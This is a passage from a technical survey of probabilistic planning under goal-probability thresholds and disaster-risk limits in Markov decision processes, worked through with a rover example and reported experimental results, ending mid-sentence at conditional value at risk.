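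In the rover's basic problem, the Shortcut has the highest probability of reaching the goal, 0.97. With a margin of 0.1, ApproxProb accepts the Shortcut and the Ridge (0.90) but not the Road (0.80), and AtLeastProb with p = 0.85 accepts the same two routes. On worse terrain, if the best route succeeded with probability 0.30, ApproxProb would accept a route that succeeded with probability 0.20, while AtLeastProb would accept none. Because ApproxProb always has a solution, it is a way to save computation but a poor acceptance rule.

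Sometimes the user hopes for a proof that no policy reaches the goal with the required probability. In simulated penetration testing, the planner plays an attacker on a computer network, and the network's owner wants to know whether any attack could reach the customer data with a probability above, say, 0.01.

### Loops and traps

The maximum goal probabilities satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal:

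- P*(s) = 1 if s is a goal state;
- P*(s) = 0 if s is any other absorbing state;
- P*(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) P*(s′) otherwise.

If no state can recur, the planner can start from the absorbing states and work backwards. Loops cause trouble. Suppose that the rover can drive freely between two camps, A and B, and that from A it can also attempt a crossing, which leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a dead end otherwise. The equations for the two camps are

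P(A) = max{0.9, P(B)} and P(B) = P(A).

The correct value is 0.9 for both camps, but any other shared value from 0.9 to 1, such as 0.95, also satisfies the equations. If both values are 1, each is supported only by the other, even though a rover that shuttled between the camps forever would never reach the goal. In a shortest-path problem every step has a cost, so endless shuttling has an infinite total cost, but here shuttling has no cost.

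Value iteration finds the right solution if every state except the goal starts at 0. P(A) rises to 0.9, then P(B) does, and nothing changes after that. If both values start at 1, they stay there. Starting low would therefore solve the problem, except that value iteration has to build every state the agent could reach, and the faster methods need to start high. Heuristic search keeps an optimistic estimate for each state it has reached, follows the actions that look best under those estimates, and lowers the estimates as it explores further. Once an action looks worse than another even under an optimistic estimate, the search can ignore the states reached only through it.

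Trap elimination makes high starting values safe. A trap is a set of non-absorbing states that the agent never leaves if it follows the actions that currently look best. When both camps have value 1, driving to the other camp (value 1) looks better than the crossing (value 0.9), so A and B form a trap. The planner merges them into one state and keeps only the actions that lead out, here the crossing. The merged state's equation is P = 0.9, which has a single solution. Merging doesn't change the maximum goal probability, because the rover can always get from either camp to the other, so both must have the same maximum. The planner then alternates between searching and eliminating traps until no trap is left.

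A planner with the right values can still extract a useless policy. When both camps have the value 0.9, driving from A to B has the same value as the crossing, and a planner that breaks the tie in favour of driving would make the rover shuttle between the camps forever. To prevent this, the planner must pick actions inside a merged state that lead to the exit.

Kolobov and colleagues look for traps among all the actions that tie for best, whereas Steinmetz and colleagues look only among those that the current policy uses. At the start of a search, nearly every state has the value 1 and nearly every action ties, so the first method may have to examine almost the whole problem. The second examines only the part that the current policy can reach, but it can need many more rounds. On one family of delivery problems, it averaged over 20,000 rounds, compared with 11 for the first, and ran more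 slowly despite visiting far fewer states.

### Stopping once the threshold is settled

For AtLeastProb, the planner can stop as soon as its bounds on the goal probability show whether p is achievable. For each state, it keeps a lower bound that starts at 0 (1 for goal states) and an upper bound that starts at 1 (0 for non-goal absorbing states). Updates only raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one, and P* always lies between them.

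In the extended rover problem, a stranded rover can try to free itself. With p = 0.85, the planner can stop after looking at the immediate outcomes of the Ridge, because these give a lower bound of 0.90 on the probability of reaching the goal. It doesn't have to consider the other routes or decide what a stranded rover should do. With p = 0.99, the planner can use upper bounds to show that no policy passes. While "stranded" has an upper bound of 1, the Road can't be ruled out, because its upper bound is 0.80 + 0.20 × 1 = 1. Once the planner finds that a stranded rover reaches the goal with probability at most 0.90, the upper bounds are 0.98 for the Road, 0.981 for the Ridge and 0.97 for the Shortcut, all below 0.99.

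Steinmetz and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,089 problems, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. They adapted the problems from planning competitions, transport tasks with limited fuel, energy or money, and penetration testing. Most had a budget of one to two times the minimum needed for any chance of success. The budget applies to each run separately, and since each action uses some of it, no state can recur and there are no traps. The counts below are for MaxProb, the hardest of the three tasks. The heuristic search counts are for the best version in each case. Dead-end detection uses estimates from deterministic planning to recognise early on when the goal cannot be reached.

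| Problems solved | Value iteration | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| 925 without loops, no dead-end detection | 546 | 581 |
| 925 without loops, with dead-end detection | 658 | 718 |
| 164 with loops, no dead-end detection | 81 | 98 |
| 164 with loops, with dead-end detection | 83 | 108 |

Heuristic search outperformed value iteration even when its initial estimate was 1 for every state, which is a little surprising because that estimate carries no information. It often visited a tenth as many states, and occasionally a thousandth. On the problems with loops, most of the gain came from the new way of finding traps. The older way solved at most 84 of these 164 problems.

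Stopping early raised the number of problems solved under AtLeastProb by 8% at p = 0.2 and by 7% at p = 0.9. On problems without loops, intermediate thresholds were the hardest, because the lower bound soon passes a small p and the upper bound soon drops below a large one. Different methods were better at finding a good policy and at proving it optimal. A plain depth-first search with only a lower bound found an optimal policy sooner than a leading heuristic search in 56% of the problems that both solved and that took at least a second. Unless p had already been reached, the depth-first search then had to explore everything else to prove the policy optimal.

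With the new method, early stopping lost most of its advantage on problems with loops, so a loose threshold does not guarantee an easy computation. The planner solved problems below a certain size completely, whatever the threshold, and on larger ones it ran out of time or memory before either bound moved from its starting value.

### When the goal is a target total

The goal can be a target for total reward rather than a place. A traveller with a plane to catch, for example, cares more about the probability of arriving before departure than about the average journey time. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor maximise the probability that the total reward X reaches a target V.

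In one example, the first step brings +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that brings +1 or −2 with equal probability. The target is a total of at least 0. An agent that always plays safe succeeds with probability 0.5, and so does one that always gambles. An agent that plays safe after +1 and gambles after −1 succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This agent gambles only when it is behind, so it must know its running total.

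Once the running total is part of the state, reaching the target is an ordinary goal whose probability the planner can maximise. However, the number of states grows with the size of the rewards. Xu and Mannor prove that deciding whether the target can be reached with a stated probability is NP-hard, so there is probably no general way to avoid this growth. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete and asks whether some selection of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. The agent can take or skip each item. Taking an item adds its value to the total, but the agent survives the step only with probability 2^(−weight). The probability of surviving the whole selection is then 2^(−total weight), so a policy that reaches V with probability at least 2^(−W) exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. The enlarged model is still practical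 when rewards are whole numbers of moderate size.

Randomising never helps an agent that only maximises the probability of reaching the target, because a random policy's probability is an average over deterministic policies, and at least one of those does as well as the average. Randomising can help an agent that maximises its expected total while keeping the probability of reaching the target above a threshold.

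### What a threshold of 0.85 lets through

In the rover's basic problem, setting p = 0.85 rules out the Road, which succeeds with probability 0.80, and allows both the Ridge and the Shortcut. The Shortcut is more likely to succeed than the Ridge, but all of its failures are disasters, while nine out of ten failures on the Ridge leave the rover intact. A planner that solves AtLeastProb may return either route, depending on which it examines first. A planner that solves MaxProb returns the Shortcut, whose risk of disaster is three times the Ridge's. Choosing between the Road and the Ridge by a fair coin toss also meets the requirement, with a success probability of exactly 0.85 and a disaster risk of 0.005.

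A designer who raises p to 0.95 in the hope of more safety gets the most dangerous route, because only the Shortcut and mixtures that mostly use it meet that threshold.

### Safest first, then cheapest

Most work on choosing among policies that meet the required goal probability p uses cost. The strictest approach sets p to the maximum achievable and compares costs only among the policies that reach it. Teichteil-Königsbuch's S3P criterion, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, selects from these policies by minimising the average cost of the paths that lead to the goal. "Safest" here means most likely to reach the goal, so the Shortcut is the rover's safest route by this definition.

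Kolobov and colleagues reached the same order from an infinite penalty for dead ends, and call the resulting class iSSPUDE. When every action has a positive cost, its optimal policies coincide with those of S3P. Their solution method has two stages. The first solves MaxProb and discards every action that falls short of P*. The second changes the remaining transition probabilities to those that apply on successful runs:

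p(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) / P*(s).

This is the probability that the agent moved from s to s′, given that it eventually reached the goal. In the extended problem, the rover does best to take the Ridge and free itself if stranded, which gives P* = 0.981. It gets stranded with probability 0.09, but the share of successful runs that passed through "stranded" is 0.09 × 0.90 / 0.981, or about 0.083, and this is the weight given to the time spent digging itself out when computing the average. Dead ends have P* = 0, so they get probability 0 and drop out of the second stage, which is an ordinary shortest-path problem.

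*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a variant called MCMP, for "min-cost given max-prob", which also counts the cost of failed runs up to the moment of failure. Suppose that two plans both succeed with the maximum probability of 0.9. The first takes 10 hours when it succeeds and 2 when it fails, and the second takes 9 hours when it succeeds and 20 when it fails. S3P selects the second because it counts only successful runs, and 9 is less than 10. MCMP selects the first, which averages 9.2 hours against 10.1 for the second. If a rover uses up the same fuel and staff time whether or not it arrives, MCMP is the more suitable criterion. The paper also reports solving problems up to ten times as fast as earlier methods. The two-stage approach had been slow compared with planning with the finite penalty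 of 500, which was at least ten times as fast in the experiments of Kolobov and colleagues, mainly because it needed no trap elimination.

### Minimising the cost of successful runs

Strict orders never trade goal probability for lower cost, but a designer who is content with p = 0.85 presumably wants to. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, propose a criterion, SCC-SSP, that does this:

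minimise E[C | the goal is reached], subject to P(the goal is reached) ≥ p,

where C is the total cost of a run. With p at its maximum, this is S3P. They motivate it with a fleet of firefighting drones. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds contribute nothing to putting out the fire, and the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how quickly.

Their case against averaging over all runs rests on a small example. A safe plan takes four steps at a cost of 5 each and always reaches the goal, for a total of 20. A risky plan starts with a step that costs 5. With probability 0.4 it continues for four more steps to the goal, for a total of 25, and with probability 0.6 it ends at once in a dead end, with a penalty of 10. The expected cost of the risky plan is

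0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

A planner that minimises expected cost therefore chooses the risky plan, even though that plan fails more often than it succeeds and takes longer when it does succeed. Its expected cost is lower because its failures come early, before much cost has accumulated.

The example is a weaker argument against finite penalties than it looks. A penalty of 10 implies that reaching the goal is worth 10, but the safe plan costs 20, so an agent acting on these values would not set out at all. In the version that Kolobov and colleagues recommend, where the agent may accept the penalty and give up at any time, the risky plan is never optimal. If the penalty is below 20, giving up at the start has a lower expected cost than either plan. If it is 20 or more, the safe plan has a lower expected cost than the risky one.

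The argument has more force when a threshold is already in place and the penalty serves only to keep the total finite. Suppose the designer keeps the penalty of 10 and adds a threshold of p = 0.85. Using the risky plan a quarter of the time gives a goal probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85 and an expected cost of 19.75, still below 20. The planner therefore adds as many low-cost failures as the threshold allows, although the average cost of a successful run rises to about 20.6. A large penalty instead pushes the agent towards the highest achievable goal probability whatever p is, so the threshold has no effect.

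#### Why the cost already spent matters

The conditional cost is a ratio. With I equal to 1 on successful runs and 0 on others,

E[C | the goal is reached] = E[C × I] / P(the goal is reached).

If the agent has already spent c, the expected value of C × I is c × P(success from here) plus the expected future cost of successful runs. Because the probability of success depends on the next action, the best action in a given state may depend on c. In an ordinary expected-cost problem, c would add the same amount to every option and so would not affect the choice.

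Roche and colleagues give an instance with one state and two actions. The cautious action costs 5, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The bold action costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. If the required goal probability p is 0.64, an agent can meet it by trying the cautious action once and then the bold one, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Its average cost when it succeeds is (0.1 × 5 + 0.54 × 6) / 0.64, or about 5.8. A stationary policy cannot switch after one attempt. The best stationary policy chooses the cautious action with probability 0.53 at every visit, which gives the same goal probability at an average cost of about 6.1.

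The same dependence on past cost biases SCC-SSP towards abandoning runs that have become expensive, even if they could still reach the goal. Suppose that nine runs out of ten reach the site at a cost of 10, and that in the tenth the rover is delayed and can still arrive at a total cost of 100. If it always finishes, it succeeds with certainty at an average cost of 19. If it abandons the delayed runs, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and the average cost of a success falls to 10. With p = 0.85, SCC-SSP selects the second policy, which lowers the average by turning expensive successes into failures. Only the threshold limits how often this happens, and the criterion does not distinguish between abandoning a run by parking and abandoning it by driving into a ravine. For many tasks a late success is better than none, although a drone that arrives after the fire has burned out may be as useless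 as one that crashes.

#### Computing the policy

The algorithm of Roche and colleagues requires whole-number costs and a budget B for every run, such as a battery's capacity. It includes the total cost so far in the state and counts exceeding B as failure. Every action increases this total, so no state recurs.

The algorithm handles the ratio by guessing its value, λ, and finding the policy that minimises E[C × I] − λ × P(goal) among those that meet the threshold. That policy's own ratio becomes the next λ, and the process repeats until λ stops changing. In the delayed rover example, λ starts at 19. Always finishing scores 19 − 19 = 0 and abandoning the delayed runs scores 9 − 0.9 × 19 = −8.1, so abandoning is better and λ becomes 10. Finishing then scores 9 and abandoning scores 0, so abandoning is still better, λ stays at 10 and the algorithm stops.

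A bonus μ for success represents the threshold. The agent incurs a cost of C − λ − μ if it reaches the goal and zero if it fails. A success whose total cost exceeds λ + μ therefore counts as worse than a failure, which is the bias just described. For any given λ and μ, one backward sweep through the enlarged model finds the best policy, in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times B. The algorithm adjusts μ until the goal probability matches p. Usually no single policy matches p exactly, so the agent chooses at random, before the run starts, between one policy that falls just short of p and one that exceeds it. Roche and colleagues prove that two deterministic policies always suffice, as long as they may depend on the cost already incurred and the agent stays within the budget.

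#### How much it saves

Roche and colleagues compared SCC-SSP with S3P and with a constrained planner, which minimised expected cost plus a dead-end penalty subject to the same threshold. They ran the constrained planner with penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the best result at each of 20 evenly spaced thresholds. Nine of the 16 test problems came from Triangle Tireworld, in which a car may get a flat tyre and the shortest roads have no spares. The other seven were versions of the river-crossing problem that Freire and Delgado used.

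| Average reduction in the cost of successful runs, relative to S3P | Constrained planner | SCC-SSP |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Tireworld problems | 0–7% | 10–23% |
| Six river problems | 30–40% | 42–50% |
| River with a strong current | 0% | 23% |

The largest reductions at a single threshold were about 60%. SCC-SSP took less than five seconds on every problem, although the enlarged models had up to 1.5 million states. The constrained planner took up to 51 seconds.

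On one Tireworld problem, the constrained planner with a penalty of 100 reached the goal with certainty, however low the threshold. With a penalty of 50, it reached the goal with probability 0.94 even when the threshold was 0.15. At a threshold of 0.02, the constrained planner and SCC-SSP could be made to succeed equally often, but the constrained planner's successful runs had an average cost of 39.8, compared with 28.4 for SCC-SSP.

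These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of SCC-SSP. It is the only one of the three methods that optimises the quantity measured, as its inventors acknowledge, and the averages include thresholds that few designers would choose. Its saving over S3P can only shrink as p rises, and it disappears at the maximum goal probability, where the two criteria are the same. A stronger argument for SCC-SSP is that the designer sets p directly. The bonus K in GUBS also makes an agent more or less cautious, but the designer cannot tell from K how often the agent will succeed.

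None of these criteria helps the rover avoid disaster. If the Shortcut is also the quickest route, S3P and MCMP select it for its goal probability, and SCC-SSP with p = 0.85 selects it for its speed.

### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

The methods described so far all optimise something when choosing among acceptable policies. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) require only that the policy be acceptable, because they are concerned that an agent that maximises a badly specified objective may do so in extreme and unintended ways. They give the agent one or more quantities to track, without assuming that more of any of them is better, and an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Probabilities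 can be written as expected totals of indicators, so an aspiration can require a goal probability of at least 0.85, or combine this with a limit on the probability of disaster.

For a single quantity, the agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve from each state and after each action. In the extended rover problem, the goal probability can range from 0.80 to 0.981 at the start, from 0.80 to 0.98 after choosing the Road, and from 0 to 0.90 once the rover is stranded. A target is achievable only if it lies within the range at the start, and it stays achievable if the agent passes it on correctly from step to step.

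Suppose the aspiration is a goal probability between 0.85 and 0.93 and the rover picks the Road. The middle of the target, 0.89, lies halfway along the Road's range. If the rover gets stranded, its new target has the same width and is centred halfway along the range of that state, at 0.45, so it runs from 0.41 to 0.49. The rover can meet this target if it randomly decides whether to try to free itself, trying with a probability of about one half. Its overall goal probability is then between 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.41 = 0.882 and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.49 = 0.898, inside the original target. Any goal probability from 0.25 to 0.65 in the stranded state would have met the original target, so this way of passing on the target narrows it more than necessary. When a copy of the old target doesn't fit into the feasible range of the next state, the agent shrinks it until it does.

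Choosing an action works in a similar way, except that the agent controls the probabilities. It may pick any action as its first candidate. If that action would miss the target, the agent mixes it with another that misses it in the opposite direction. In the basic problem with a target of exactly 0.85, a rover that picks the Ridge must take the Ridge half the time and the Road the other half. A rover that picks the Shortcut must take it about 29% of the time and the Road otherwise. Both mixtures meet the target, but the first has a disaster risk of 0.005 and the second about 0.009.

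This freedom is meant to be used for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that stay close to a trusted default policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against minimising or maximising these measures, and would instead choose at random with a bias towards better scores. The formal guarantee doesn't cover these heuristics. In the example above, the riskier mixture also satisfies the guarantee.

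With several quantities, the feasible values form a many-sided shape that takes a lot of computation to find, so the agent uses a simpler shape instead. For two quantities this is a triangle. Its corners are the expected totals of a few deterministic reference policies. Each step then takes time proportional to the number of actions. Dima and colleagues have no proof of how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their tests on random tree-shaped problems the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

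The agent still does some maximising, because with a single quantity the reference policies are the ones that minimise and maximise it. If the agent picks an action whose range lies entirely below the target, it aims for the top of that range and from then on behaves exactly like a maximiser. An aspiration of "at least 0.85" has no upper limit, so a policy that maximises the goal probability also satisfies it. Narrowing the targets along the way tends to steer the agent away from maximising, but does not rule it out at the first step.

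The guarantee covers expected totals in a known model where no state recurs. If the model gives a stranded rover a 0.90 probability of freeing itself and reaching the goal, but the true probability is 0.60, a rover that aims for 0.89 by the Road achieves only 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.86. For quantities other than probabilities, a single run can differ widely from the expected total. A rover told to bring back ten rock samples on average can fulfil the aspiration by tossing a coin to decide between none and twenty. Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions that keep the variation small, but a designer who needs ten samples every time would have to write that into the specification.

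## Requiring that disastrous states be avoided with near certainty

A risk limit δ restricts only disasters, not how often the rover fails harmlessly. The strictest limit, δ = 0, requires the agent to avoid disastrous states with probability 1. A planner can check whether any policy meets this limit without using the transition probabilities.

### Avoiding disaster with probability 1

Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016), in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, give a simple procedure. It starts with every state except the disastrous ones and repeats two steps:

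- in each remaining state, remove every action that could lead outside the remaining states;
- remove every state that has no actions left.

The procedure stops when a round removes no more states. A policy that uses only the remaining actions never reaches a disastrous state, while any policy that uses another action has some chance of reaching one.

In the extended rover problem, the first round removes the Ridge, the Shortcut and the attempt by a stranded rover to free itself. The start state still has the Road and the stranded state still has the call for help, so the procedure stops. Now suppose the radio is broken, so a stranded rover can only try to free itself. The first round then leaves the stranded state with no actions, so the procedure removes that state too. The second round removes the Road, because it can lead to the stranded state, and the start state then has no actions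 left. No policy can guarantee safety in this case, even though the Road never leads directly to disaster.

The procedure depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster rules out an action just as an even chance does. The result therefore still holds if the designer has the probabilities wrong, as long as the model includes every transition that can happen. Dimitrova and colleagues rely on this in models that give each probability only as a range.

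*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes the same kind of computation for a game in which an opponent chooses the outcome of each action. The surviving states form the "winning region". The rule that permits every surviving action is called maximally permissive, because it allows every action that any safe strategy could take. It depends only on the current state, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Some shields enforce such a rule while the agent learns and acts.

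A plan that avoids disaster with probability 1 would also avoid it if an opponent, rather than chance, chose the outcomes. This is because a disaster happens after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible transitions has a positive probability. Replacing chance with an opponent can make a difference when the agent has to reach a goal. If a rover repeats a radio call until it gets through, and each call has an even chance of doing so, the rover succeeds with probability 1, but an opponent could block every call.

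In many physical systems, no useful plan can meet the requirement δ = 0. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) plans routes for small aircraft and spacecraft subject to disturbances that follow a bell curve. A gust of any size then has some positive probability, so every route near an obstacle carries some risk. The designer therefore has to choose a positive limit, and whether a plan is acceptable depends on the probabilities of its outcomes.

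### The least achievable risk

Let m(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever entering a disastrous state from s. Cano Córdoba calls this the minimum reachability probability, and 1 − m(s) is the highest achievable probability of avoiding disaster. It satisfies:

- m(s) = 1 if s is a disastrous state;
- m(s) = 0 if s is any other absorbing state;
- m(s) = min over a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′) otherwise.

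With a working radio, m(start) = 0. With a broken one, m(stranded) = 0.10. The risks are then 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for the Road, 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.019 for the Ridge and 0.03 for the Shortcut. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.019, so a limit of 0.01 is infeasible. The Road is no longer the safest route, because it strands the rover more often than the Ridge does.

Loops again allow the equations to have several solutions. If the rover from the earlier example can drive freely between camps A and B, and a failed crossing from A, which has probability 0.1, now ends in disaster, the equations are m(A) = min{0.1, m(B)} and m(B) = m(A). They hold for any shared value from 0 to 0.1. The correct value is 0, because the rover can avoid disaster by driving between the camps forever. Value iteration finds this value if every state except the disastrous ones starts at 0. This starting point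 is also optimistic, so a planner that searches for the least risk avoids the traps that complicate the search for the highest goal probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki gave an early formulation of planning under a risk limit, in which the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping the risk from every starting state of interest to at most δ. They had in mind processes such as a chemical plant, where the reward is the plant's yield and it seems wrong to subtract a penalty for an explosion that might kill people. Requiring the limit from every starting state is stricter than requiring it on average. If the rover is equally likely to start at either of two sites, with risks of 0.001 and 0.019, the average risk is 0.01, but the risk from the second site is nearly twice that.

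Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm maximises ξ × (expected reward) − (risk), where ξ is a weight. With ξ = 0, the agent learns a minimum-risk policy, which tests whether the limit is feasible. The algorithm then raises ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. On their six-by-six grid with a limit of 0.13, the minimum-risk policy met the limit from all 25 squares outside the error states and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but broke the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two. Raising ξ amounts to lowering a disaster penalty of 1/ξ, so the algorithm can miss good policies that no penalty makes optimal. Geibel and Wysotzki present it as a heuristic.

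Geibel and Wysotzki also applied their learning algorithm to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller sets the outflow, which should stay close to a target, while random inflows push the tank's level up and down. A controller that could observe the level learned to keep it within bounds in essentially every test run, while one that had to fix its outflows in advance did so in about 99% of runs. When the chemical concentrations also had to stay within bounds, the lowest risk the learner reached was 0.062. This does not prove that no policy can meet a stricter limit, such as 0.05, and Geibel and Wysotzki expected that more observations would reduce the risk. Stricter safety limits also made the outflow less steady. Tightening the limit on the tank's level from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the mean squared deviation from the target outflow from about 0.008 to 0.020.

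### A step, a mission or a lifetime

A risk limit means little until the designer says what period it covers. If each mission has an independent risk δ, the probability of at least one disaster in n missions is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.001, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% over 10 missions, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 missions at 0.001, the designer has to limit the risk per mission to about one in a million.

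These figures assume that disasters on different missions are independent. Suppose instead that the only danger is a software fault that has a probability of 0.001 of being present, and that affects either every mission or none. The risk over 1,000 missions is then still 0.001. If at most one of the missions can end in disaster, the risks add up to 1. A designer who knows only the risk per mission therefore knows only that the lifetime risk is between 0.001 and 1.

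Over an unending run, any constant positive risk per step makes disaster certain, because the probability of avoiding it for n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to 0 for every per-step risk q above 0. A rover that patrols forever with a risk of one in a million per step has a 63% chance of disaster within a million steps and a 99.995% chance within ten million. It cannot meet any limit below 1 on the probability that disaster ever occurs. The designer can instead limit the risk within k steps, which Cano Córdoba calls a bounded property, or let the rover retire to a safe place. In principle the risk could also shrink as the run goes on. Daily risks that start at 0.005 and halve each day add up to 0.01, but few machines become safer that quickly.

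### Separate limits and the sum bound

The limit on the tank's level can apply to the whole run or to each step separately. A joint limit requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the level stays within bounds at every step. Separate limits require that, at each step t, the probability of a violation is at most δ_t. The two differ for the tank because a level that is too high at step 3 may be back within bounds by step 5. If violations were permanent, the probability of being in a disastrous state would never fall, so a limit at the last step would cover all the earlier ones and amount to a joint limit.

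Separate limits give a much weaker guarantee in such cases. With 100 steps and a limit of 0.01 at each, the probability of at least one violation could be 0.01 if the same runs violate the bounds at every step, about 0.63 if violations at different steps are independent, or 1 if every run has a violation at exactly one step.

A designer can still use separate limits to enforce a joint one. Let I_t be 1 if there is a violation at step t and 0 otherwise. Whenever there is at least one violation, the sum I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N is at least 1. The indicator of "at least one violation" therefore never exceeds this sum, and taking expectations gives

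P(at least one violation) ≤ P(violation at step 1) + … + P(violation at step N).

If the designer divides the joint limit δ into allowances that add up to δ, any plan that keeps to every allowance also meets the joint limit. This follows from Boole's inequality, which does not require the events to be independent.

The bound is conservative because it counts a run with several violations several times. Ono and colleagues show that it is exact if no run can have two violations. If all N violations always occur together, the true risk is only δ/N. If they are independent, the bound is almost exact. With a joint limit of 1% shared equally among the steps, the true risk is then at least 0.995%, however many steps there are. Ono and colleagues argue that the bound is also close to exact in most route-planning problems, because hitting one obstacle seldom implies hitting another.

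How the designer divides δ affects performance. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Equal allowances give the same safety margin everywhere, but a good driver passes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and keeps well away on the straight, where going closer gains nothing. Their planner chooses the allowances together with the route, whereas some earlier methods fixed them at equal values.

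Dimitrova and colleagues also add up step risks, but their method can be far more conservative. It adds the one-step probabilities of disaster for the actions along each possible path and requires every sum to stay within δ. For a rover that takes the Ridge, gets stranded and tries to free itself, the sum is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The policy's true risk is 0.019, because only 9% of runs face the second danger. With a limit of 0.02, the method rejects an acceptable policy.

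In one of their examples, the agent enters a particular state with probability 0.1 and then faces a 0.1 chance of disaster at every step, with no way out. The true risk is 0.1, but the path total is infinite. Since disaster is inevitable from that state, the designer can label the state itself as disastrous, which reduces the path total to 0.1. The path total can overstate the risk, but it makes planning simpler. The planner can treat the unused part of δ as an allowance, include it in the state and solve the problem by dynamic programming.

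### Totals that do not measure the risk

Many planning methods allow limits only on expected totals, and it is easy to choose a total that differs from the probability of disaster, for example by discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, to the total. If all of a policy's disasters happen at that step, a limit of 0.01 on the discounted total allows a probability of disaster of about 0.075. An agent can also meet the limit by postponing disaster instead of preventing it.

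The discounted total is exactly the probability that disaster strikes before the run ends, if the run ends at random with probability 1 − γ after each step. This is because the probability that the run is still going after t steps is γᵗ. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this reading, and *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses it to interpret its discounted measure of safety. With γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps. This might suit a rover whose mission could end at any moment, but not one that will certainly drive for 200 steps. For that rover, the designer could multiply the limit by 0.13. A discounted limit of 0.0013 guarantees a true risk of at most 0.01, though it is needlessly strict about early disasters.

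Designers discount the risk mainly for convenience. If reward and risk have the same discount factor, their weighted sum is an ordinary reward function, and Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm is guaranteed to converge for a fixed weight in a finite MDP. They suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the undiscounted risk to check whether the limit is met, which requires two estimates per state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward but not the risk, and notes that an optimal memoryless policy may then not exist.

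Counting visits causes the opposite error when the agent can return to an unsafe state or stay in it for several steps. Suppose a rover must keep out of a protected area. On one route it enters with probability 0.01 and then spends ten steps there on average, each counted as a visit, so the expected number of visits is 0.10. On another it enters with probability 0.05 and leaves after one step, so the expected number is 0.05. A limit of 0.06 on expected visits accepts the second route and rejects the first, although the rover is five times as likely to enter the area on the second. By the same argument as for Boole's inequality, the expected number of visits is never below the probability of entry, so any route that meets the limit also keeps the probability of entry within it. But expected visits rank the two routes in the wrong order unless the harm grows with every step inside.

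The remedy is to add to the state a yes-or-no marker of whether a disastrous state has been entered, and to charge a cost of 1 only when the marker changes. The expected total cost is then the probability of entry. Tkachev and colleagues prove for a very general class of processes that the probability of reaching a set equals an expected total cost in a suitably modified process. A constrained MDP can therefore limit the probability of failure, although Ono and colleagues remark that it cannot because it bounds only expected costs. Their remark is correct for a cost such as fuel, because a plan that uses 10 litres on average may use 20 or more in up to half of all runs.

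### Writing the limit in temporal logic

Temporal logic gives designers a compact notation for such requirements. F means "at some point", G means "at every point", ¬ means "not", and P with a subscript limits a probability. The requirement that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state be at most δ is

P≤δ [F unsafe],

which is equivalent to P≥1−δ [G ¬unsafe]. A limit on the first k steps is P≤δ [F≤k unsafe]. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes Reach(unsafe) instead of F unsafe and uses p for the risk limit, which is easy to mistake for a goal threshold.

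The operator U, for "until", combines safety with a goal. The formula P≥0.85 [¬unsafe U goal] requires a probability of at least 0.85 that the agent reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. It does not restrict what happens afterwards, so the designer still needs a separate limit on the probability of F unsafe.

The notation also covers rules about the order of events, such as never attempting two crossings without recharging in between. Tkachev and colleagues translate each formula into an automaton that tracks how much of the rule the agent has fulfilled or broken. They then run the automaton alongside the MDP. For a wide class of formulas, the planner only has to optimise the probability of reaching some set of states of the combined system, either once or infinitely often.

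### How bad the worst cases are

A risk limit treats all disasters alike. If a crash on the Ridge could destroy either the rover or an inhabited camp below, the limit is the same in both cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. For a loss X and a tail fraction ε, it is the mean loss in the worst ε of cases. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, use the formula

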